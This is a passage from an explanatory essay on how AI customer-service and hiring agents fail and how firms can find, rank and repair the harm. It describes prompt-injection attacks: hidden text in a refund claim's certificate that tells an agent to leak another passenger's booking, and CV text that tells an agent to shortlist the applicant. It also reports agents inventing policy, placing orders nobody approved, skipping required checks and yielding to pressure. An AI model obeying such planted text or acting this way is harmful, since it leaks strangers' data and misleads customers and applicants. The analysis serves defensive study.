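An engineer then opens a conversation that led to a complaint and finds that one of the passages the model received came from the old refund page. The document store's history shows when the policy changed, and the review period begins on that date, even if the first complaint came months later. ASIC similarly starts the period on the date a firm reasonably suspects the failure first occurred and caused loss, and it criticised firms whose policies could shorten it.

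If the log contains an identifier for each passage, one query lists every conversation in which the old page reached the model. Staff still have to read the replies, since the model may not have used the page in some of them. If the error came from a sentence in the operator's instructions instead, the engineer selects the conversations that took place while that version of the instructions was in use.

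Without identifiers, the engineer has to search the text. A keyword search for "day before departure" will miss "you can cancel until the evening before you fly". An embedding model helps find such paraphrases by converting each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The engineer ranks all the replies by closeness to the known false one, and staff read down the ranking until matches become rare. The ranking will include many correct replies, because "you can have your money back" and "you cannot have your money back" are about the same subject.

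The 24 complaints can help estimate how many false replies the search misses. Suppose it finds 1,050, including those sent to 21 of the 24 people who complained. That is seven in eight of the known cases, so if these are typical, there are about 1,200 false replies in total. But people who complain may have had longer or clearer conversations, which would make their cases easier to find and the estimate too low.

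Some errors have no shared cause in the documents or instructions, because the model happened to pick a word that led to a false answer. An engineer can ask the same version of the agent the same question 200 times and count how often it gives that answer. The count shows roughly how many cases to look for, provided the supplier has not changed the model since.

A search of the agent's replies will also miss failures in which the agent said nothing false. The commentary on Mondaq gives the example of a bank customer who writes "That transfer was not mine." The chatbot may answer politely and accurately but not pass the message to the fraud department. To find these cases, the bank has to search what customers wrote and compare the results with the fraud department's files.

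The airline next compares its list of exposed customers with its booking records to find those who bought another ticket after the chat or whose refund claim it rejected. It also checks who else was on each booking. Customers who have not yet acted need a correction at once. The 120 who lost money need to be repaid a total of $48,000.

If the records do not show who relied on the false rule, ASIC advises giving customers the benefit of the doubt, making payments automatic where possible, and not assuming that customers who don't respond are content. Paying $400 to all 1,200 customers would cost the airline $480,000, ten times the actual loss. The airline may prefer to ask each customer for proof, but this shifts the cost of its poor records to the people it misinformed, and some of them will not reply. Keeping good logs costs both the airline and its customers less than either approach. ASIC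 blames underinvestment in systems for firms' slowness in finding failures and repaying losses.

### The risk priority number

The airline cannot fix every failure at once, so it has to decide which to work on first. In FMEA, teams traditionally give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence measures how often the failure happens, and detection measures how likely the failure is to go unnoticed until it does harm. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN).

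Three invented rows for the refund agent show how this works. The false refund rule appears in 100 conversations a month, and nothing checks the replies against the current policy. Five times a month, the agent cancels and refunds the wrong booking, and the airline usually notices within hours because the payment does not match. About once every two months, a customer writes that he has to cancel because he has chest pain and cannot breathe, and the agent asks for his reservation number.

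| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a false refund rule | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| Misses a medical emergency | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Refunds the wrong booking | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |

If the team ranks by RPN, it would work on the false refund rule first and the emergency second. If it ranks by severity and uses the other scores only to break ties, the emergency comes first, the wrong booking second and the false refund rule last. That seems right for the emergency, since a man could die while the agent waits for a reservation number. It is less obviously right for the other two, because ten customers a month lose $400 each through the false rule.

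The main objection to the RPN is that its scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of several scores has no clear meaning. The ranking can therefore depend on how the team numbered its scale. If the team had labelled the three levels of occurrence in the table 3, 4 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the order of the levels and the facts would be unchanged. But the emergency would now rank above the false rule, with a score of 10 × 3 × 9 = 270 against 6 × 5 × 8 = 240, reversing their original order.

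Multiplication can also make very different failures look equal. A slow reply that scores 3 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection has an RPN of 90, the same as the missed emergency. Such ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products.

The scores are still useful because assigning them makes teams discuss how often a failure happens and whether anyone would notice it, and because they help sort a worksheet with 300 rows. The RPN is least likely to mislead if the team compares it only among failures of similar severity and never uses a low number to justify ignoring a failure that could kill someone.

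### Severity by probability: MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, avoids multiplication. An analyst chooses a severity category and a probability level for each hazard, and finds the level of risk in a table:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
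| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, "eliminated", is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. A catastrophic hazard cannot be rated low risk unless it is eliminated, however rare it is, whereas a low enough occurrence score can shrink any RPN. The table also has no detection score, so a team cannot lower the risk just by claiming that someone would notice the failure.

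The standard's severity categories do not suit a helpdesk. A catastrophic outcome is a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million, and losses under $100,000 are negligible, so a customer's lost airfare would be negligible too. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the categories for agents that process audit documents. Its most severe level is a failure that compromises the integrity of the whole process. This makes sense for an auditor, but it measures damage to the operation rather than to a person. The airline could define its levels by what happens to the customer. Death or lasting injury would be catastrophic, being stranded or unable to pay for essentials would be critical, a loss that the airline can repay within weeks would be marginal, and a minor inconvenience would be negligible.

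The probability rating depends on what is counted. The standard's example values define "remote" as between one in a million and one in 1,000. The agent misses an emergency in one conversation in 200,000, so per conversation the hazard is remote and the risk is serious. But at 100,000 conversations a month, the chance of at least one missed emergency in a given month is about 39%, which counts as frequent and makes the risk high. The standard describes each probability level both for a single item and for a whole fleet, and an agent that holds thousands of conversations at once is more like a fleet. The airline should choose the unit before it fills in the table, so that it isn't tempted to pick whichever gives the more convenient rating.

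If the team counts failures per conversation, the false refund rule is occasional and marginal and the wrong booking is remote and critical, so both are medium in the table. The emergency therefore ranks first, as it did when ranked by severity, and the other two tie. To separate them, the team has to estimate how many people each one harms and how much they lose. If a wrong cancellation costs a family $1,500 in new tickets and a hotel, five a month cost $7,500, while the false rule costs $4,000. A team with estimates like these can rank financial losses without the RPN or the table, but it still needs one of them to rank the emergency unless it puts a monetary value on a life.

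### "The error rate is low, so the harm is small"

The hypothetical airline's manager might object to this ranking, arguing that the false refund rule can do little harm because the agent states it in only one conversation in 1,000.

At the airline's volume, an error rate of one in 1,000 still affects 100 customers a month. Estimating harm requires multiplying the error rate by the number of conversations, which a company increases when it advertises its agent on every page. The manager would have a much better case if the same agent handled 500 conversations a month.

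The rate also counts all errors equally. The wrong cancellation is 20 times rarer than the false refund rule, but by the estimates above it costs customers almost twice as much. Boston and colleagues similarly point out that easy cases dominate an average, so a system with 87% average accuracy may be reliable on routine work and still fail unpredictably on the complex cases where mistakes are most serious.

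Their experiment gives this only limited support. They ran an audit system 220 times on invented documents, and their monitors produced 10,453 findings. They sent the 243 critical findings to a human and left the rest to automated tracking. But 220 of the 243 came from a quirk of the simulator. The other 23 reflected the system's own behaviour and would have been easy to miss among more than 10,000 minor findings. The monitors also could not distinguish documents containing planted errors from clean ones, because the system had larger faults that affected everything. The study includes no data from a system in use, and most of its authors work for a company called Reins AI.

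Errors may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose 2,000 of the airline's monthly conversations are in Vietnamese, and the current refund policy exists only in English, so retrieval returns the old page for Vietnamese questions. If all 100 false statements occur in these conversations, the overall rate is still one in 1,000, but the rate for Vietnamese speakers is one in 20. These customers may also find it harder to complain in English, which would hide the problem further. The same concern applies to hiring agents when their errors fall mostly on one group of applicants. An operator can check for this by calculating the error rate separately for each language, ticket type and form of access, such as screen readers, although small groups will need larger samples.

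The manager's best reply is that people make mistakes too. If the airline's clerks state a false refund rule in one conversation in 200, the agent makes this error one-fifth as often, and switching it off would send customers to a worse source. The telephone call in Moffatt's case shows that customers who reach an employee may still not hear the rule that matters. Human errors can also share a cause, since an outdated staff manual can mislead every clerk, just as an outdated page misleads the agent.

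The comparison is fair only if it includes the number of conversations. Suppose the clerks handled 20,000 conversations a month before the agent was introduced, because many customers gave up waiting. At one error in 200, they gave 100 false answers, as many as the agent gives now. But 80,000 more conversations now take place each month, and nearly all of them contain the correct rule. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the extra customers would have done without an answer. Those who would have found the correct rule on the website gained little.

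Even if an agent is more accurate than the clerks, that also does not excuse a company for leaving a known error uncorrected. The CMA holds firms to the same rules for people and agents, and a company that found a clerk giving out a false rule would be expected to correct her. Fixing the agent is often easier than retraining staff, because a single correction to the document store applies to every later conversation.

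The airline probably has no reliable figure for the clerks' error rate, so it would have to measure it. It should compare the clerks and the agent on the same kinds of request, using the same definition of an error, and record how severe each error is. It would need about 3,000 conversations from each to distinguish an error rate of one in 200 from one in 1,000 with reasonable confidence.

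## Helpdesk agents: false answers, wrong actions and no way to reach a person

Different types of helpdesk agent mistakes leave different traces. A false answer stays in the chat log, and a wrong refund shows up in the payment records. A customer who gives up because she cannot reach a person may leave only a short, polite conversation that used no staff time, and some companies count such conversations as successes.

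### Invented and outdated answers

An agent can state a rule that never existed or one that has expired. Cursor's support agent invented a rule when it told customers that a login fault was company policy. Support replies often cite a policy to explain a restriction, so an LLM can produce such a reply even if it has retrieved nothing on the subject. The airline's withdrawn refund page leads to the other error, stating an expired rule. An engineer can tell the two errors apart by searching the document store, because only an expired rule has a page there to delete.

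In February 2026, shoppers found several faults in Olive, the AI assistant of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain. According to The Conversation, Olive talked about its "mother", gave wrong prices for basic items, and answered a question about one product's price by checking the stock and explaining pickup fees. Comments from Woolworths suggest the remarks about a mother came from scripts several years old. An old decision tree probably triggered them when a shopper typed something that looked like a date of birth. The wrong prices probably had another cause. An LLM can reliably give current prices only if the software looks them up in a live database, and if that lookup is unreliable, the agent can quote old ones.

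Woolworths removed the scripts after customers complained. Olive's pricing errors matter more, because a shopper on a tight budget may use the prices to choose her groceries. Each loss is small, and she may not notice it at the till. Woolworths warns users that Olive may make mistakes, but she can't work out from a general warning which price to check.

A false answer can also harm someone who never used the agent. New York City ran a chatbot that advised business owners, and journalists from The Markup and The City tested it in 2024. TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business chatbot* reports that it suggested landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal housing subsidy. It also told businesses that they could refuse cash, which city law forbids, and misstated the rules on the minimum wage. A landlord who followed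 the voucher advice would risk a penalty, but the tenant would lose the flat and would have no way of knowing that a chatbot had played a part. The tests don't show how many landlords acted on such answers.

The city's previous administration defended the chatbot and promised to fix it. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, singled it out as a problem at a press conference on the city's budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026).

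### Wrong and unauthorised changes

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes agents that grant a change the policy forbids from agents that skip a required step, such as identification or confirmation. An agent can also make a permitted change to the wrong record.

A persistent customer may lead an agent to make changes that the policy forbids. The model receives the policy and the customer's messages as one long text, and both affect what it writes next. As the customer adds reasons why her case is special, the conversation may start to resemble ones in which a clerk gives in. If the cancellation tool accepts any reservation number, only the model's reading of the policy prevents a forbidden cancellation.

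An agent can also make an unauthorised change by doing more than the user asked. When a journalist asked a general-purpose agent to find cheap eggs, it placed an order that nobody had approved. A refund agent makes the same mistake if it treats a question about cancelling a booking as a request to cancel, and the customer may not get her seat back.

An agent that changes the wrong customer's record can harm two people. Suppose two passengers called Nguyen are booked on the same flight, and the agent cancels the wrong booking. The customer in the chat reads that her trip is cancelled and stays at home, but her booking still stands and she gets no refund. The other passenger finds out at the airport. He has no chat to show, so the airline has to start from his booking and look for the tool call that changed it.

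### Another customer's data

The simplest leak happens when the agent opens a booking for anyone who knows its number. A stranger who finds a discarded boarding pass can then learn when its owner will be away from home.

Hidden instructions are harder to guard against. The model receives a stranger's support ticket in the same stream of tokens as the operator's instructions, and it cannot reliably treat only the operator's text as instructions. Suppose an attacker asks the invented airline for a refund and attaches a medical certificate containing white-on-white text instructing the agent to look up another passenger's reservation and include the details in its reply "for verification". A clerk wouldn't see the hidden text, but the agent reads it and, if it complies, sends the other passenger's itinerary to the attacker.

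The attack needs text from an outsider, a tool that reads private records and a way to send the result out. A helpdesk agent usually has all three. An identity check does not stop the attack, because the attacker can truthfully identify himself before he sends the certificate. The passenger whose details leak took no part in the conversation, so she is unlikely to report the leak. The airline can search its tool logs for conversations in which the agent read a record that did not belong to the verified customer. Some of these will be innocent, such as a parent asking about a child's separate booking, so staff would still have to read them.

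### When an abandoned chat counts as resolved

An anonymous New Yorker described the fourth failure in a public comment to the city. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that the commenter, returning a call from a pharmacy, had to yell at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dosage, the customer could either go to the pharmacy in person or give up on the prescription. The commenter did not ask for a direct line to a person and would have accepted voicemail.

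A columnist for the news site Lookout had a similar experience with a company that owed the columnist a consulting fee. The system rejected a tax form because the signature was from the previous year. The columnist submitted a newly signed form repeatedly over two weeks, but the system kept rejecting it. A US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau post on chatbots in banking describes complaints about circular answers that send people back to lists of frequently asked questions, and also mentions unreliable answers. *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) cites a Qualtrics survey in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it.

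One cause is how companies measure success. Brinsa describes "containment", the share of conversations that never reach an employee. A customer who gives up and closes the chat raises containment as much as one who gets a refund.

Suppose the airline's agent passes 10,000 of its 100,000 monthly conversations to staff, which gives a containment rate of 90%. The airline then moves the transfer option to the bottom of a menu, and 3,000 of the customers who would have reached a person give up instead. Containment rises to 93%, and the manager reports an improvement, although 3,000 more people went without help. (All these figures are invented.)

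An abandoned chat isn't always a failure either, since many customers read a correct answer and leave without replying. The airline could check whether the customer phoned about the same booking within a week, and whether the booking shows what she asked for. It could then ask a sample of the others. It should report results separately for each type of request, because an average would hide the customers who most need a person. According to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*, New York City cites older research by the consultancy Gartner in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes.

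Publicity can also draw attention away from this failure. In January 2024, the chatbot of the British parcel firm DPD could not help a customer find a missing parcel, so he got it to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. The exchange spread on social media, and DPD disabled the chatbot.

### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. It would cover telephone menus as well as AI chatbots. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* and Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) set out its main duties. A business would have to:

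- tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system
- offer a single step, such as a button, voice command or menu choice, that transfers them to a person, without making them justify the request or go through further automated stages
- if nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, tell them how else to get a person's help, for example by telephone, by email or by leaving a message with a stated time for the reply
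- keep machine-readable records of the conversations for at least three years.

If a business offered none of the specified ways to reach a person, the city would presume that it was engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable practice unless the business showed otherwise. The proposal also covers companies that advertise customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" send people to menus that do not address their inquiries. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) quotes the same provision, which also covers "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information" and so could apply to false answers. Companies could not avoid responsibility by blaming the technology, an argument that also failed for Air Canada.

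Infobae lists the fines as $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for any later one within two years of an earlier penalty. Companies might also have to compensate customers. Airlines and national banks would be exempt because they are under federal jurisdiction, so the rule would not apply to the invented airline.

The rule is not in force, and the proposal sets no effective date. On 26 November, the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), still described the rule as proposed. National Law Review gives 19 November 2026 as the date of the public hearing and the deadline for comments, while Legal 500 gives 18 December for both.

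A single-step transfer to a human would be a large change for some companies. Under the bank policy in *τ-Knowledge*, a customer may have to ask for a human four times. That policy would probably conflict with a single-step transfer unless the bank also provided a separate button. The three-year records would help a company trace people who received a false answer, but they would also give an attacker more private conversations to steal.

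Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asks how anyone would decide whether a chatbot solves a problem. This is a fair objection to the provision on unhelpful answers, but the duty to offer a transfer is much easier to check. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that reaching a person will help if that person has to follow a script or lacks the authority to fix the problem. For example, if the pharmacy's telephone staff could not change a prescription, a faster transfer to them would not help a customer who needed one changed.

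From 1 January 2027, a California law, AB 1609, will give companies with yearly revenue above $500 million 15 minutes to connect a customer who asks for a person. Otherwise, the company must schedule a call-back within one business day. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, a company that makes a reasonable effort complies even if it misses the 15 minutes. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the limit would push staff to end calls early to get to the next caller. That could happen if a company adds no staff, and its records would then show fast transfers and repeated calls from the same people.

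### How the τ-bench tests work

*τ-bench* and its successors let researchers test agents for wrong actions before any customer is at risk. The designers write a policy, fill a database with invented customers and orders, and give the agent tools that read or change the records. A second LLM plays a customer with a goal and some facts. In an airline task, the customer might want to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow her to, and keep arguing when the agent refuses.

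When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. The agent fails if it cancelled the ticket or changed anything else it should have left alone. *τ²-Bench* also checks the conversation against written statements about what should have happened in it.

Kang and colleagues sort the tasks into those where the agent must prevent a change that the policy forbids and those where it must correctly make a change that the policy allows. The telecom tasks add steps that only the customer can take, such as changing a setting on her phone. The agent has to diagnose the fault, tell her what to do and then verify that it worked.

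These tests cover only some of the failures described above. They can miss a disclosure to a stranger because, unlike a wrong cancellation, it doesn't change the database. Kang and colleagues point to a separate benchmark, *CRMArena-Pro*, for tests of confidentiality.

### Succeeding every time: pass^k

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would then have about a 66% chance of succeeding in all of four attempts and a 43% chance in all of eight.

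The score for a whole benchmark is the average of pass^k over its tasks, which can differ a lot from the average success rate raised to the same power. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but pass^4 is 66% for the first and 90% for the second. The second agent is easier to manage because the airline can send the tenth kind of request straight to a clerk. If the airline doesn't do this, everyone with that request will get a wrong result.

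Kang and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 four times on each task, with GPT 4.1 simulating the customer and no additional safeguards. The last column below is a simple calculation of what pass^4 would be if all tasks in a domain were equally hard.

| Domain | Tasks | Success in one attempt | Success in all four | If tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64% | 46% | 17% |
| Retail | 114 | 80% | 60% | 41% |
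| Telecom | 114 | 38% | 19% | 2% |

The measured values are well above those in the last column, so the failures cluster in particular tasks. The agent still failed at least once on 27 of the 50 airline tasks. It was much better at refusing forbidden changes than at making permitted ones. It got 18 of the 24 airline tasks with a forbidden change right every time, but only five of the 26 that required a permitted change. A company that worried only about fraud might be satisfied with this agent, but customers entitled to a change would often not get it or would get the wrong one.

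GPT 5.4 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and its successors may do better. The newer models' scores on *PersonaChatBench* come from different cases and a different scoring method, so they can't be used to measure how much pass^4 has risen. Adding a second LLM that gave the agent the policy's next required step at each turn raised average pass^4 across the three domains from 42% to 62%.

A customer usually makes one attempt, so the single-attempt success rate describes her chances better than pass^k does. The company needs pass^k to know whether it can promise the same treatment to everyone who makes the same request. It can't use the consistency score from Rabanser and colleagues for this, because consistent failure also raises that score.

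### Skipped checks behind correct outcomes

Comparing databases will not catch an agent that skips a required check but happens to take the right action. Suppose a customer of the fictional airline writes that she has travel insurance, and the agent cancels her trip and refunds her without opening the reservation. She does have insurance, so the final database is correct.

*Near-Miss*, a 2026 study by Rabinovich and colleagues, is part of a line of work that looks for failures after the conversation has ended. Such an audit has to examine the record of tool calls as well as the outcome. For the refund, the policy requires the customer to be insured, so an auditor would identify the call that returns the customer's insurance status and check whether the agent made it before cancelling. If the call is missing, the agent relied on the customer's word.

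The harm from skipping the insurance check depends on how often customers are wrong about their insurance. Suppose the agent skips the check in 500 of its 5,000 monthly refunds, and 2% of those customers are mistaken. The airline then makes ten wrong refunds, and the other 490 look correct. If customers learn that the agent does not check, the 2% will rise, and so will the airline's losses, even though the agent has not changed.

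The corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found suggest that such cases are common. Kang and colleagues' analysis of the policies shows how many procedural requirements an agent could skip. They classify 67.4% of requirements as procedural in the airline domain, 98% in telecom and nearly 100% in retail. Most of these can be checked just before the agent changes a record, but in telecom the order of the steps matters for 54% of requirements, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. If an agent tells a customer to reset her phone before diagnosing the fault, a check on a later tool call comes too late to prevent the error.

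### What changes when the customer telephones

In many voice agents, one program turns the caller's speech into text, an LLM writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Other agents process the audio directly. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems, covering both designs and a mix of the two, on 213 scenarios from airline service, healthcare staffing and IT support. Each scenario ran five times with a simulated caller.

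To pass on accuracy, a system had to leave the database in the correct state, keep to the policy and the facts, and say codes and amounts correctly. The published averages imply that, depending on the system, 17% to 55% of the conversations that left the database correct failed at least one of the other two conditions. The share was lowest for a chain built on GPT-5.4. In such a failure, a caller might be booked on the right flight but told the wrong fee.

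Voice agents also make errors that cannot occur in a typed chat. For example, the software may transcribe a "B" in a caller's booking code as a "P". The usual measure of transcription accuracy counts wrong words, so it barely registers this error, but the resulting code is useless or opens someone else's booking. Among the chained systems, those that correctly transcribed less than 70% of names, codes and similar details completed 37% of tasks on average, against 60% for the rest. Many also failed to respond when a caller said something very short or spelled out a word. An agent can also read out a wrong confirmation code, which is just as hard to catch because the caller has no reason to doubt it.

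Reliability was poor. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the best pass^5 for accuracy, at 28%, although it passed at least once in five attempts on 71% of scenarios. These figures are not directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' results, because *EVA-Bench* calculates pass^5 by raising the share of attempts that passed to the fifth power. A scenario with four passes out of five therefore contributes 33%, whereas it would contribute nothing if the measure counted only scenarios that passed every time.

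Callers also face delays. The three most accurate chained systems took more than five seconds on average to respond when they had to use a tool, and a caller may take that silence for a dropped line. The systems that processed speech directly were much better at taking turns, but reviewers' software flagged policy violations in more of their conversations. This may be partly because these systems completed more conversations and so had more chances to break a rule.

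Bogavelli and colleagues then repeated 90 of the scenarios with a French accent, with coffee shop noise, and with both. The accent alone cut task completion by an average of 10 percentage points in the chained systems, and by 17 in the worst of them. Accent and noise together cut it by 19 points. The systems that processed speech directly showed no significant loss of accuracy from the accent.

The callers were simulated, and one accent does not represent all the ways people speak. But the drop was large enough that an airline with many callers who speak English as a second language should test its telephone agent on recordings of their speech.

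## Hiring agents: qualified applicants rejected without knowing why

Unlike a customer whose refund never arrives, a rejected applicant usually can't tell what she has lost, because she doesn't know whether a careful recruiter would have interviewed her. The employer doesn't find out either, because it never sees her work.

Suppose a hospital advertises nursing posts and receives 2,000 applications. Software extracts the text of each CV, and an LLM scores it against the job criteria. The agent ranks the applicants, a voice agent interviews those near the top, and everyone else gets a rejection email. An applicant can lose her chance at any of these stages.

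### From CV to rejection

The first stage, parsing, turns the CV file into plain text or into fields such as employer and dates. If a CV has two columns, the software may read straight across the page and attach one job's dates to another. This could be why an agent credits a nurse with two years of experience when she has five. The LLM then correctly scores the wrong work history, so testing the LLM on clean text would not reveal the error.

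Like the medical certificate sent to the refund agent, a CV can contain hidden instructions, in this case to shortlist the applicant. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested such instructions on four LLMs with public weights. Separating the CV's text from the hiring rules in the prompt, and stating who may change those rules, cut the success rate of the hidden instructions from about 96% to below 6%. The paper also tested what happened when recruiters without the necessary authority asked the agent to waive a requirement or reject a qualified person. The same kind of separation cut the success rate of these requests from about 65% to 1%. In both cases, a qualified applicant may lose an interview place to someone else and have no way of finding out why.

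At the scoring stage, the LLM can miss a qualification or fail to detect that one is absent. Roy and colleagues made 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India by removing required qualifications from a suitable CV or adding preferred ones, then asked the models to check each qualification separately. When three requirements were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the gaps and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. For a software engineering post, removing the three requirements lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but when asked for a yes-or-no decision, it still shortlisted every version of the CV. If the hospital has only 100 interview places, shortlisting unqualified applicants this readily leaves fewer places for qualified nurses.

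A score can also depend on a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany a protected trait. A gap in employment may reflect an illness, and a graduation date gives a good idea of someone's age. Deleting names and birth dates from CVs removes neither the gap nor the graduation date, so an LLM that marks down long gaps will mark down people who took a long break for cancer treatment, even if the word "cancer" isn't in their CVs.

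An LLM may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own output. A nurse who wrote her own CV would then score below an equally qualified nurse who had a chatbot polish hers. Roy and colleagues' audit can't detect this bias, because GPT-5.6 wrote all their baseline CVs. The hospital could test for it by having an LLM rewrite 100 real CVs without changing any facts, then comparing the scores.

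### Ranking and cutoffs

When an agent compares applicants directly, the order it receives them in can affect the result. Roy and colleagues gave four models pairs of CVs in both orders, and all four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the opposite effect with different models and prompts, where the first of four candidates gained an average of 0.11 of a place. An employer therefore can't correct for order with a fixed adjustment, but it can repeat each comparison in several orders, at extra cost, or score each CV separately.

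Separate scores need a cutoff, and the right one depends on the model. Roy and colleagues found that, on a scale of 0 to 100, the cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. If the hospital keeps a cutoff of 60 when its supplier changes the model, different nurses will pass, even with the same criteria and applicants.

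### Automated interviews

In an automated interview, a voice agent asks the questions and software often transcribes the answers. Bogavelli and colleagues' results for simulated helpdesk callers with a French accent suggest a similar risk in interviews. If the software garbles the name of a drug in a nurse's answer, a recruiter who reads only the transcript may conclude that the nurse doesn't know her medicines. An agent that interprets a long pause as the end of an answer can also cut off an applicant who stutters. Keeping the recording would at least let someone check what the applicant said.

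Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment gives some reason to use such interviews anyway. They randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI-led interviews resulted in more job offers, and more of the applicants were still in the job a month later. However, human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group, so the experiment supports letting AI ask the questions but provides little evidence about letting it reject applicants. People whose speech the software misrecognises could also have worse results even if the average improves.

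### What happens to the applicant's data

An agent that sorts applications also collects names, contact details and employment histories, which may stay in its database long after a rejection. In 2025, security researchers found two flaws unrelated to language models in McHire, a platform that McDonald's restaurants use to handle applications through a chatbot. They logged in with "123456" as both the user name and the password, and could then open other people's records by changing a number in a request.

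This type of leak can harm even applicants whom the agent assessed perfectly. Someone who knows where a person has just applied for a job can pose as the employer and ask for her bank details. She would have little reason to be suspicious because she is expecting a message.

### Why these failures are mostly silent

Wrongful rejections are harder to detect than bad hires. If a hospital hires an unsuitable nurse, her colleagues will notice within weeks. If it rejects an excellent one, she works somewhere else, and the hospital has no record of her performance to check its decision against. Its hiring records can therefore look good even while the agent rejects many suitable applicants.

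The applicant usually gets a standard email. Derek Mobley, who later sued the software company Workday, suspected automation because one rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The hour suggested that nobody had read his application, but he couldn't tell from it whether the decision was wrong. Delaying each rejection email would have removed even that clue. According to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, one reason there are few lawsuits is that many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

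A qualified applicant learns little from repeated rejections, because employers may share a software supplier. Suppose ten recruiters each have a 10% chance of overlooking a nurse's experience. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will overlook it about once in ten billion cases. But if ten hospitals use the same parser and it always misreads her CV's layout, all ten will reject her, and she may reasonably conclude that she isn't good enough.

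Rejected applicants may not learn whether AI was used even if they sue. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

To estimate how many applicants the agent wrongly rejects, the hospital has to review rejected applications. If the agent advances 320 of the 2,000 applicants and 5% of the other 1,680 should have advanced, 84 people missed out on an interview. A recruiter who reads 100 random rejected applications, without seeing the agent's scores, would find about five that should have advanced.

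### Audits of LLM screening

Most audits use a method from labour economics. Researchers write one CV, put different names on it to suggest a race or gender, and see whether the decision changes. Since the qualifications are the same, a consistent difference in decisions must come from the name.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models using about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each model decided whether to offer telephone interviews to 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, offered interviews to applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap Kline, Rose and Walters found when they sent fictitious applications to large US firms where people made the decisions.

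In the 13 newer models, the gap disappeared or reversed. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest reversal by race, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training may have overcorrected, but they did not test this. They rightly object to bias in either direction, since a White applicant who loses an interview because of his name suffers the same kind of harm.

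Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 40 pairs of first names and surnames on 12 CVs and had the models rate applicants, shortlist them and rank them four at a time. They also tested lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5, about half the advantage reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

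When the four CVs in a ranking were identical apart from the names, the models always declared a tie. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually recognised it as a fairness test. The researchers therefore also had the models rank CVs of varying quality, rotating the names among them, which made the test much harder to spot. An employer that audits an agent only by swapping names on one CV, and sees a tie, learns very little about how the agent ranks real applicants.

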